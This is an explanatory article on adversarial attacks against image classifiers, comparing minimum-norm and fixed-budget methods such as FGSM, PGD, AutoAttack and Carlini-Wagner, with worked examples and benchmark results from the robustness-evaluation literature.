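# Adversarial attacks that seek the nearest decision boundary, compared with attacks at a fixed budget

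## What are the two ways of searching for an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. The input is usually a photograph. A neural network classifies the original correctly but mislabels it after the attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Researchers mostly produce adversarial examples to measure how robust a classifier is, and they search for them in two ways. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging change within a set size limit.

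A perfect solver for either search would determine whether a given input can withstand changes of a given size, and the two solvers would always agree. No such solver exists for large networks. Actual attacks only approximate the search and fail in different ways, so the choice of attack affects how robust a model appears.

### Inputs, scores and the size of a change

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers studying adversarial examples divide them by 255, so that every component lies in the range [0,1]. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and assigns the class with the highest logit. A softmax function usually then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1, which does not change the label because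 softmax preserves their order.

The margin of an input is the logit of its correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The model classifies the input correctly if the margin is positive and incorrectly if it is negative. If the margin is zero, the top two classes tie and the input is on the decision boundary. Sign conventions vary. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the negative of the margin as a loss, so a loss above zero means the attack succeeded.

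The change that the attacker adds to the input is the perturbation, written δ. Its size depends on the choice of ℓp norm:

- ℓ0 counts the components that change. On colour images Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count whole pixels instead, however many of a pixel's three channels differ.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
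- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

The same perturbation has very different sizes in different norms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 components. If each component shifts by 8/255, the size of the perturbation is about 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1. A perturbation size is therefore meaningless without its norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception exactly. They use ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most earlier work did.

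Most of the attacks that researchers compare are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower any score. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption as conservative and realistic, since an attacker who can only submit inputs to a model can often train a substitute, attack it and use the result against the original model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, also assumes that the attacker knows the model completely.

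An attack can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a bus, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of the targeted ones, so on a ten-class problem an attacker can run nine targeted attacks and keep the result closest to the original input. Direct untargeted attacks take less computation, but Carlini and Wagner consider them often less accurate.

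### The two problems written out

For an input x with correct class y, the minimum-norm problem is

> minimise ‖δ‖, subject to margin(x + δ) ≤ 0 and every component of x + δ in [0,1].

The size of the smallest δ that satisfies the constraint is the minimal distance of x. The constraint counts a tie as a misclassification, so if any perturbation succeeds, there is a smallest one that does. That perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary, because if it ended past the boundary, the attacker could shorten it slightly and still succeed.

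The fixed-budget problem is

> maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every component of x + δ in [0,1].

Here ε is the budget, the largest perturbation size allowed, and the loss is a function that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct class. Liang and colleagues call the two problems the min-radius form and the max-loss form. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) call the two families of attack MinNorm and FixedBudget in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, and derive both from a single trade-off. An attacker wants both a confident misclassification and a small perturbation, but improving one usually worsens the other. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, however low the confidence, while a fixed-budget attack looks for the most confident misclassification it can reach with a perturbation no larger than ε.

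Both formulations date from 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the minimum-norm problem for image networks, in a targeted version with the ℓ2 norm and pixel values confined to [0,1]. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, posed the fixed-budget problem for systems that detect malware in PDF files. Their attacker lowers the detector's score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. They rejected stopping just across the decision boundary because a defender could defeat such an attack by moving the detection threshold slightly. That argument applies to an attacker who wants to get a file past a working detector, but someone measuring how close the boundary is has no reason to go past it.

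Suppose the loss is the negative of the margin and both problems can be solved exactly. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the lowest reachable margin never rises as ε grows. It is positive while ε is below the minimal distance and zero or negative from there on, so an input survives budget ε exactly when its minimal distance exceeds ε. One minimum-norm solution therefore shows whether the input survives at any budget, while a fixed-budget solution shows this for only one. Solving the fixed-budget problem repeatedly in a binary search over ε would narrow down the minimal distance, halving the remaining interval each time.

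This equivalence depends on which loss the attack maximises. Many fixed-budget attacks maximise cross-entropy, the most common training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With three or more classes, a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong label. If the probabilities are 0.34 for the correct class and 0.33 for each of two others, the label is right and the loss is about 1.08. If they are 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for one rival and 0 for the other, the label is wrong but the loss is only about 0.71. An attack that maximised the loss perfectly could therefore return the first point even if the second was also within the budget. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, object to loss maximisation on similar grounds, because the loss is a proxy for misclassification and raising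 it does not guarantee that the label will change.

### A linear example

Both problems have exact solutions when the margin is a linear function of the input. Take an "image" of two pixels, two classes, and

> margin(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5.

At x = (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 1.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 2, so the classifier is right. The gradient of the margin is (3, 4) at every point.

In the ℓ2 norm, the attacker's best direction is directly against the gradient. The gradient's length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so each unit of distance reduces the margin by 5, and the minimal distance is 2/5 = 0.4. The perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which leads to the point (0.26, 0.18), where the margin is 0.78 + 0.72 − 1.5 = 0.

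The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker can change both pixels by the full amount. Lowering each by t reduces the margin by 7t, which gives a minimal distance of 2/7, or about 0.286. The ℓ1 norm adds the changes together, so the attacker does best to change only x₂, the pixel with the larger weight. Lowering x₂ by 2/4 = 0.5 is just enough to reach the boundary, and it takes x₂ to 0, its lowest permitted value. If the starting margin had been any larger, the attacker would have had to change x₁ as well.

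With a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the best perturbation is (−0.18, −0.24). This leaves a margin of 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, so the attack fails. With a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeds and lowers the margin to −0.5. Because a larger perturbation always lowers the margin further, the attack uses the whole budget and returns a perturbation of length 0.5, although 0.4 would have been enough.

Linear classifiers, like the one with two pixels and a straight boundary, have adversarial examples just as neural networks do, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Szegedy and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. To reduce a lightly regularised linear classifier to zero accuracy on its training images, they needed an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel (a root-mean-square figure). For two networks with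 hidden layers, they needed 0.058 and 0.065. Heavier regularisation raised the figure for linear classifiers to 0.14, but also caused many more errors on clean digits.

### What a success or a failure proves

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point and the problem is no longer convex, so an attack that follows the gradient can reach a point where no small step helps even though a better perturbation exists elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues describe the simplest such failure, in which the descent settles in a local minimum where the detector still flags the file. Szegedy and colleagues note that their method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but finds only an approximation because neural networks are non-convex. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started a fixed-budget attack from many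 random points around the same image. They found many widely separated local maxima, but the loss values at these maxima were similar.

According to Liang and colleagues, the fixed-budget problem has a difficult objective, because the loss is not concave, but its constraint is simple for the usual norms. An attacker can take a gradient step and then project the result back within the budget, as projected gradient descent does. The minimum-norm problem has a simple objective, the norm, but its constraint is difficult because the set of misclassified inputs has a complicated shape. Minimum-norm attacks differ largely in how they handle that constraint. The Carlini-Wagner attack, for example, turns it into a penalty. Mixed-integer programming can find exact solutions, but only for small networks of certain types.

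In the linear example, a poor solver that only ever lowers x₂ would reach the boundary at (0.5, 0) when used as a minimum-norm attack in ℓ2, and return a distance of 0.5. A perturbation of this size does flip the label, but the minimal distance is 0.4. With a fixed budget of 0.45, the same solver would get only as far as (0.5, 0.05), where the margin is still 0.2, and fail even though the input is vulnerable at that budget.

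Any successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the minimal distance, and anyone can check the bound by running the classifier on the perturbed input. A failed attack gives no bound, and likewise a minimum-norm attack that returns 0.5 does not rule out an adversarial example at 0.45. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, shows how misleading failed attacks can be. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

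Only a proof can show that no perturbation below some size changes the label. Finlay and colleagues describe these certified lower bounds as often pessimistic, with a large gap between the proven distance and the distance found by the best attack. Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark for a similar reason and rely on attacks.

### Robust accuracy, curves and customary budgets

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for ℓp norms, even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because inputs whose adversarial examples it fails to find are counted as robust.

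The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls it the robustness–perturbation curve and defines its height at ε as the share of inputs whose minimal distance is greater than ε. For example, five images might have minimal distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, where 0 marks an image that the model already gets wrong. The curve then falls from 80%, the model's ordinary accuracy, at a budget of 0 to 40% at a budget of 0.5. If an attack returns 0.55 instead of 0.4 for the third image, the estimate at 0.5 rises to 60%, but the estimate at 0.6 doesn't change because both distances are below 0.6.

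Comparing attacks also requires a common measure of computation. The usual unit is the query, which is one forward or one backward pass through the model. An ordinary gradient step takes two queries, a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Counting steps would be misleading because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, and so make many more passes per step. They allow each attack 2,000 queries per input, enough for 1,000 ordinary steps.

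Researchers have settled on a few values of ε for fixed-budget evaluations. Most results are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 |

Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that no permitted perturbation should change an image's true label. RobustBench uses both CIFAR-10 values and the ℓ∞ value for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues add an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet, though they prefer to report the whole curve rather than a single point on it. The ImageNet ℓ2 budget is six times as large as the one for CIFAR-10, but it covers far more pixels. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 3.0 shifts each component by about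 two of the 255 steps between black and white. A perturbation of size 0.5 shifts each component of a CIFAR-10 image by about the same amount.

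## How does a fixed-budget attack maximise the loss?

White-box fixed-budget attacks use the gradient of the loss, as training does, but they change the pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the network's weights to lower it. The attacks differ mainly in how many steps they take, how long each step is and which loss they maximise.

### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy at the original image and shifts every component by the whole budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

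> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1, −1 or 0. If the loss were linear, this would be the best perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step for a linear loss runs along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε:

> x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓ loss(x, y) / ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖₂.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this version the Fast Gradient L₂ method. In both cases the attacker clips the result to keep every component in [0,1].

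In the two-pixel example, the margin was 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.5 and the image was (0.5, 0.5). With the negative margin as the loss, the gradient is (−3, −4) and its sign is (−1, −1). One step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 moves the image to (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.1, so the attack succeeds. A budget of 0.25 moves it to (0.25, 0.25), where the margin is 0.25. No attack can succeed at that budget, because the minimal ℓ∞ distance is 0.286. Under an ℓ2 budget, one step lands on the exact solution from the earlier calculation.

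Small shifts add up across an input with many components. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, FGSM moves the score by εmn, which grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. FGSM finds the perturbation that maximises a linear classifier's loss within the budget exactly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that a budget of 0.25 raised the error of one such classifier, a logistic regression separating handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a deeper network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

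The paper took these results as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this because it found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. That non-linearity would make the gradient at the original image a poor guide to the loss further along the FGSM direction. Results on ImageNet are consistent with this. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2/255, but accuracy then stayed roughly level as the budget grew sixteenfold to 32/255.

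### Many steps and a projection

Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. Their basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call IFGSM, repeats

> xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₖ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the clip function moves each component to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and in the valid pixel range. They set α to 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, and ran a few more steps than it takes to reach the edge of the budget, such as 10 steps for a budget of 8/255. BIM did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48/255, but it did not improve at larger budgets.

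Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack of Mądry and colleagues, has the same structure but usually starts from a random point within the budget. Despite its name, it ascends the loss:

> xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · gₖ).

For an ℓ∞ budget, gₖ is the sign of the gradient, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the gradient divided by its ℓ2 length. The projection P returns the perturbation δ to the nearest point within the budget:

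- In ℓ∞, P replaces each component δᵢ with max(−ε, min(ε, δᵢ)).
- In ℓ2, P leaves δ alone if ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and otherwise multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

Clipping the perturbed image to [0,1] at the end cannot push the perturbation back over the budget, because the original image already lies in that range and clipping can only shrink the change to each pixel.

Suppose PGD attacks the two-pixel image with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, starting from the random point (0.5, 0.9). The first step moves the point by (−0.3, −0.4) to (0.2, 0.5). The perturbation is now (−0.3, 0), which is within the budget, and the margin is 1.1. The second step makes the perturbation (−0.6, −0.4), which has length 0.72, so the projection shrinks it to (−0.42, −0.28). The margin is now −0.36, so the image is misclassified. Further steps move the point along the edge of the budget towards (0.2, 0.1), where the margin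 reaches its minimum of −0.5.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in adversarial training to generate the examples the network trains on. They justified this with Danskin's theorem, which states that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction for changing the weights that lowers the worst-case loss. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee it.

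### Which loss to climb

Cross-entropy is only a proxy for misclassification. If it is below log 2 (0.69), the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right. The prediction is certain to be wrong only when cross-entropy exceeds log K, where K is the number of classes, because the correct class then has less than an equal share. Between these values, an attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted label. This range is wide, since log K is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

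Cross-entropy also fails when a network is very confident. Its gradient is

> ∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0. A tiny gradient would do no harm by itself, because PGD uses only its sign or direction. But if the correct logit exceeds a rival's by 200, the rival's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. If all the rivals are this far behind, the whole gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist.

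Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Almost every entry of the network's cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. They then divided all the logits by a constant, trying 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing by a positive constant changes no predicted label, so the classifier was exactly as robust as before, but PGD now estimated its robustness much more accurately. With the original logits, even their improved version of PGD left robust accuracy at 79.67% when it used cross-entropy, while other attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

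The margin loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner, is the negative of the margin:

> margin loss = maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y.

This loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident, because the loss contains no probabilities. However, multiplying all the logits by a constant also multiplies the loss and its gradient by that constant, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme factor could still cause numerical trouble.

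Their own proposal, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, divides out the scale:

> DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For a correctly classified input the value lies between −1 and 0. The denominator favours points at which the runner-up is close to the correct class and the third class is far behind, so the attack concentrates on one rival. The loss needs at least three classes, since two logits have no third.

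The table compares the losses for an input whose correct class has logit 10 and whose rivals have 8 and 5.

| Loss | Original logits | 50 added to each | Each multiplied by 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Margin loss | −2 | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all three losses unchanged, but only DLR is also unchanged when the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the improved PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The averages for the margin loss and DLR are close, but on individual networks the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

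### Choosing the step size automatically

PGD's other weakness is its fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that the best step size varied from one network to the next. They also found that with most fixed steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and shortens them when progress slows. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

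Each update blends the ordinary PGD step with the previous movement, a technique called momentum:

> zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + ηₖ gₖ)
>
> xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

Here zₖ₊₁ is the point that plain PGD would move to with step size ηₖ. The momentum term keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly while the steps are long.

Auto-PGD reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

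1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

At the first checkpoint, the first condition halves the step size unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. After halving, the search restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because short steps are most useful near the best candidate. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from 2ε to ε/128.

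Auto-PGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It lost mostly on networks with masked gradients, where PGD with a constant step of 2ε did best. Steps this long amount to a random search partly guided by the gradient, which helps when the gradient is misleading.

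### AutoAttack and the published defences

Croce and Hein combined Auto-PGD with two existing attacks into AutoAttack, a fixed sequence with no settings to tune. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four members. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the passes each member makes on an input it cannot break.

| Order | Member | Runs | Passes |
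| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | one untargeted run of 100 steps | 200 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR | 100 steps for each of nine target classes | 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB, a minimum-norm attack | 100 steps for each of nine target classes | 2,727 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 5,000 random trials without gradients | 5,000 |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that increase the loss. It uses only the network's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

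Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recently published defences and compared the results with the robust accuracy that the original papers reported. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93% for one network by Wang and Zhang, and from 64.25% to zero for an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues. It fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an evaluation that used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

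The targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. It lowered robust accuracy below the published figure on 45 of the 49 networks, and on its worst network it came within 12 points of the best attack. Each of the other three fell short by at least 59 points on some network. For a discontinuous classifier by Xiao and colleagues, the original paper claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB left it at the clean value of 79.28%, while the targeted Auto-PGD reduced it to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44% and the four together to 18.50%.

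AutoAttack also lowered the published figures in all nine tests of randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run, and by more than 10 points in seven of those tests. FAB was unsuitable for these defences because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness in the classifier often restores the correct label. Fixed-budget attacks continue past the boundary, so the same randomness is less likely to undo them.

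### Why robust models cost the most to test

AutoAttack stops testing an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds. An image that the first attack breaks takes at most about 200 passes, while one that withstands every attack takes 9,727. If 70% of the test images withstand every attack, they add about 6,800 passes per image, averaged over the whole test set. If 30% do, they add about 2,900. Scionis and colleagues report up to 7,566 queries for AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budgets and object that a user can neither lower this number for a rough estimate nor raise it for a tighter one.

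Over half of the 9,727 passes go to Square Attack, which often changes the result little. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation still classified 59.54% of images correctly after the targeted Auto-PGD attack, and 59.53% after all four attacks. Square Attack matters when the gradients used by the other attacks are misleading, which a tester cannot always know beforehand.

### Faster attacks from 2024

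Melamed and colleagues reduced the computation by choosing better target classes. AutoAttack targets the nine rival classes with the highest logits, but the rival with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. In the linear example, the minimal ℓ2 distance was the margin divided by the length of its gradient, 2/5 = 0.4. If the margin over a second rival were 3 and its gradient had length 10, that rival would be only 0.3 away. Their fixed-budget attack, MALT, uses the same ratio to estimate which class boundaries are nearest in a deep network. It takes the 100 rivals with the highest logits and divides each one's logit gap to the predicted class by the length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. It then runs Auto-PGD with the DLR loss against the nine rivals with the smallest ratios.

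The estimate is exact only for linear models. Melamed and colleagues argue that networks are nearly linear at the scale of a typical adversarial perturbation, and they prove a version of this for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions. Their measurements on larger networks show that the gradient barely changes along random directions but changes more along adversarial ones, which is consistent with the objection to the linear explanation of FGSM. The ranking still seems to work despite this nonlinearity. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack could not break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

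MALT needs 1,900 passes per surviving input. In timed runs it was on average five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. The smaller speed-up on CIFAR-100 again reflects early exits, since AutoAttack breaks more of those images before reaching its slower attacks. MALT is only slightly stronger than AutoAttack. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points on five ImageNet networks, which is one to three images out of 5,000, and by 0 to 0.07 points on four CIFAR-100 networks. On CIFAR-10 a new ranking of the classes could find nothing extra, because AutoAttack already targets all nine incorrect classes.

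Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, changed the loss instead. Their probability margin attack (PMA) maximises

> p_max − p_y,

the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct one. Like the margin loss, this is positive exactly when the label is wrong. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two others: p_y times the gradient of −log p_y, which pushes the correct class down, plus p_max times the gradient of log p_max, which pulls the strongest rival up. While the network still favours the correct class heavily, the first part has much the larger weight. At the decision boundary the weights are equal, and the attack moves in the same direction as it would with the margin loss.

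For the first 25 of its 100 steps, PMA uses only one of the two probabilities in its loss, and then it switches to the full loss. Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 adversarially trained networks from the top of the RobustBench rankings, with the customary ℓ∞ budgets. Robust accuracy under PMA was lower than under AutoAttack on two networks, the same on one, and higher on the other 26, by at most 0.37 points. PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Adding a targeted Auto-PGD run raised the time to 25%, and the combination gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

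Results on these networks do not show how PMA performs when a network is extremely confident. When p_y is close to 1 and p_max is close to 0, both parts of PMA's gradient vanish, just as with cross-entropy, so PMA would also fail on a network with a logit gap of 200. PMA also has no gradient-free component like Square Attack for networks whose gradients are useless.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robust accuracy. Xie and colleagues ran PMA and 16 other attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks and counted an image as robust only if it survived all 17. On nine of the networks, robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure. On the tenth it was 0.99 points lower, at 67.07% instead of 68.06%.

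## How do penalty attacks such as Carlini-Wagner minimise the perturbation?

Penalty attacks replace the constraint that the image be misclassified with a term in the objective that is large while the classifier is still right. They do this because no formula projects an image onto the set of misclassified inputs, whereas a fixed-budget attack can project a perturbation back within its budget. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and the penalty. The penalty's weight is difficult to choose, because the attack stops short of the decision boundary if the weight is too small and may cross it further away than necessary if the weight is too large.

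### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues built the first attack of this kind for image networks. For a target class t, they minimised

> c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to every component of x + δ in [0,1].

The loss is low when the network predicts the target class. The constant c multiplies the distance, so lowering c makes success easier but allows a larger perturbation. They solved the problem repeatedly in a line search over c, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. One version of L-BFGS keeps every variable within set limits, so pixel values stay in the valid range.

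*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes the attack as reliable but too computationally intensive for adversarial training, which would have to solve a constrained optimisation problem for every training example.

### The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty but moved the constant to the other term and replaced the loss, the optimiser and the treatment of the pixel range. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

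> ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠t zᵢ − z_t, −κ),

where the zᵢ are the logits at x′. The difference inside f is the amount by which the target class trails the strongest other class. An untargeted attack uses max(margin, −κ) instead. With κ = 0 the function is a hinge: it is positive until the attack succeeds and zero afterwards, so beyond the boundary only the distance term acts and pulls the image back. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when measuring distances, and raised it to produce high-confidence examples that also fool other networks.

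Carlini and Wagner chose a hinge on the logits as their penalty after comparing seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST cases. Against random target classes, this hinge and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the mean distance was 25% larger with cross-entropy. The hinge succeeded in only 44% of cases when applied to probabilities instead of logits.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a single constant has to balance the distance term and the hinge loss throughout the search. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from the original image to the adversarial example, so the gradient of the hinge loss stays roughly the same size. Softmax probabilities change exponentially, and for one loss based on them, the average gradient grew from 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. With that loss, a constant large enough to start the search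 is about 500,000 times too large at the end, so the distance term has almost no effect.

To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable w instead of δ and sets

> x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid image. Carlini and Wagner wanted to avoid clipping the image after each step because it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum between steps. If the clipping is instead done inside the objective, a component that has gone far past 1 has zero gradient, so nothing draws it back. In their tests, clipping inside the objective increased the mean distance for random targets by 18%. Clipping after each step did about as well as the tanh variable, within 3%, so the choice of penalty mattered much more than the choice between these two.

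The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size of each variable using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent reached equally good solutions but took longer. The attack can start from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of stopping in a poor local minimum. Finally, it rounds every pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. Rounding sometimes undoes the attack, in which case a greedy search adjusts one pixel at a time until the attack works again.

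### Searching for the constant

The two-pixel example from earlier shows what c does. The margin there starts at 2 and falls by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance along the shortest route to the boundary. At distance t along that route, with κ = 0, the untargeted objective is

> t² + c · max(2 − 5t, 0).

In an example where a perturbation of size t leaves a margin of 2 − 5t, the attack minimises t² + c·max(2 − 5t, 0). Before the boundary at t = 0.4, this objective has slope 2t − 5c, so its minimum is at t = 2.5c if that falls short of the boundary. With c = 0.1, the minimum is at t = 0.25, where the margin is still 0.75 and the attack fails. At c = 0.16, the minimum reaches the boundary. Raising c further does not move it, because only the t² term remains past the boundary, and that term increases with t.

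For any linear classifier with margin m and gradient length g, the threshold for c is 2m/g². An image with a margin of 4 and a gradient length of 2 would need c to be at least 2, over twelve times the value in the example. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would divide the threshold by 100 without moving the boundary. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that in real networks the best value of c varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models.

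The attack therefore has to search for c separately for each image. In the two-pixel example, a binary search between 0.1 and 1 would succeed at 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and then fail at 0.15625, where the optimum is at a distance of 0.39.

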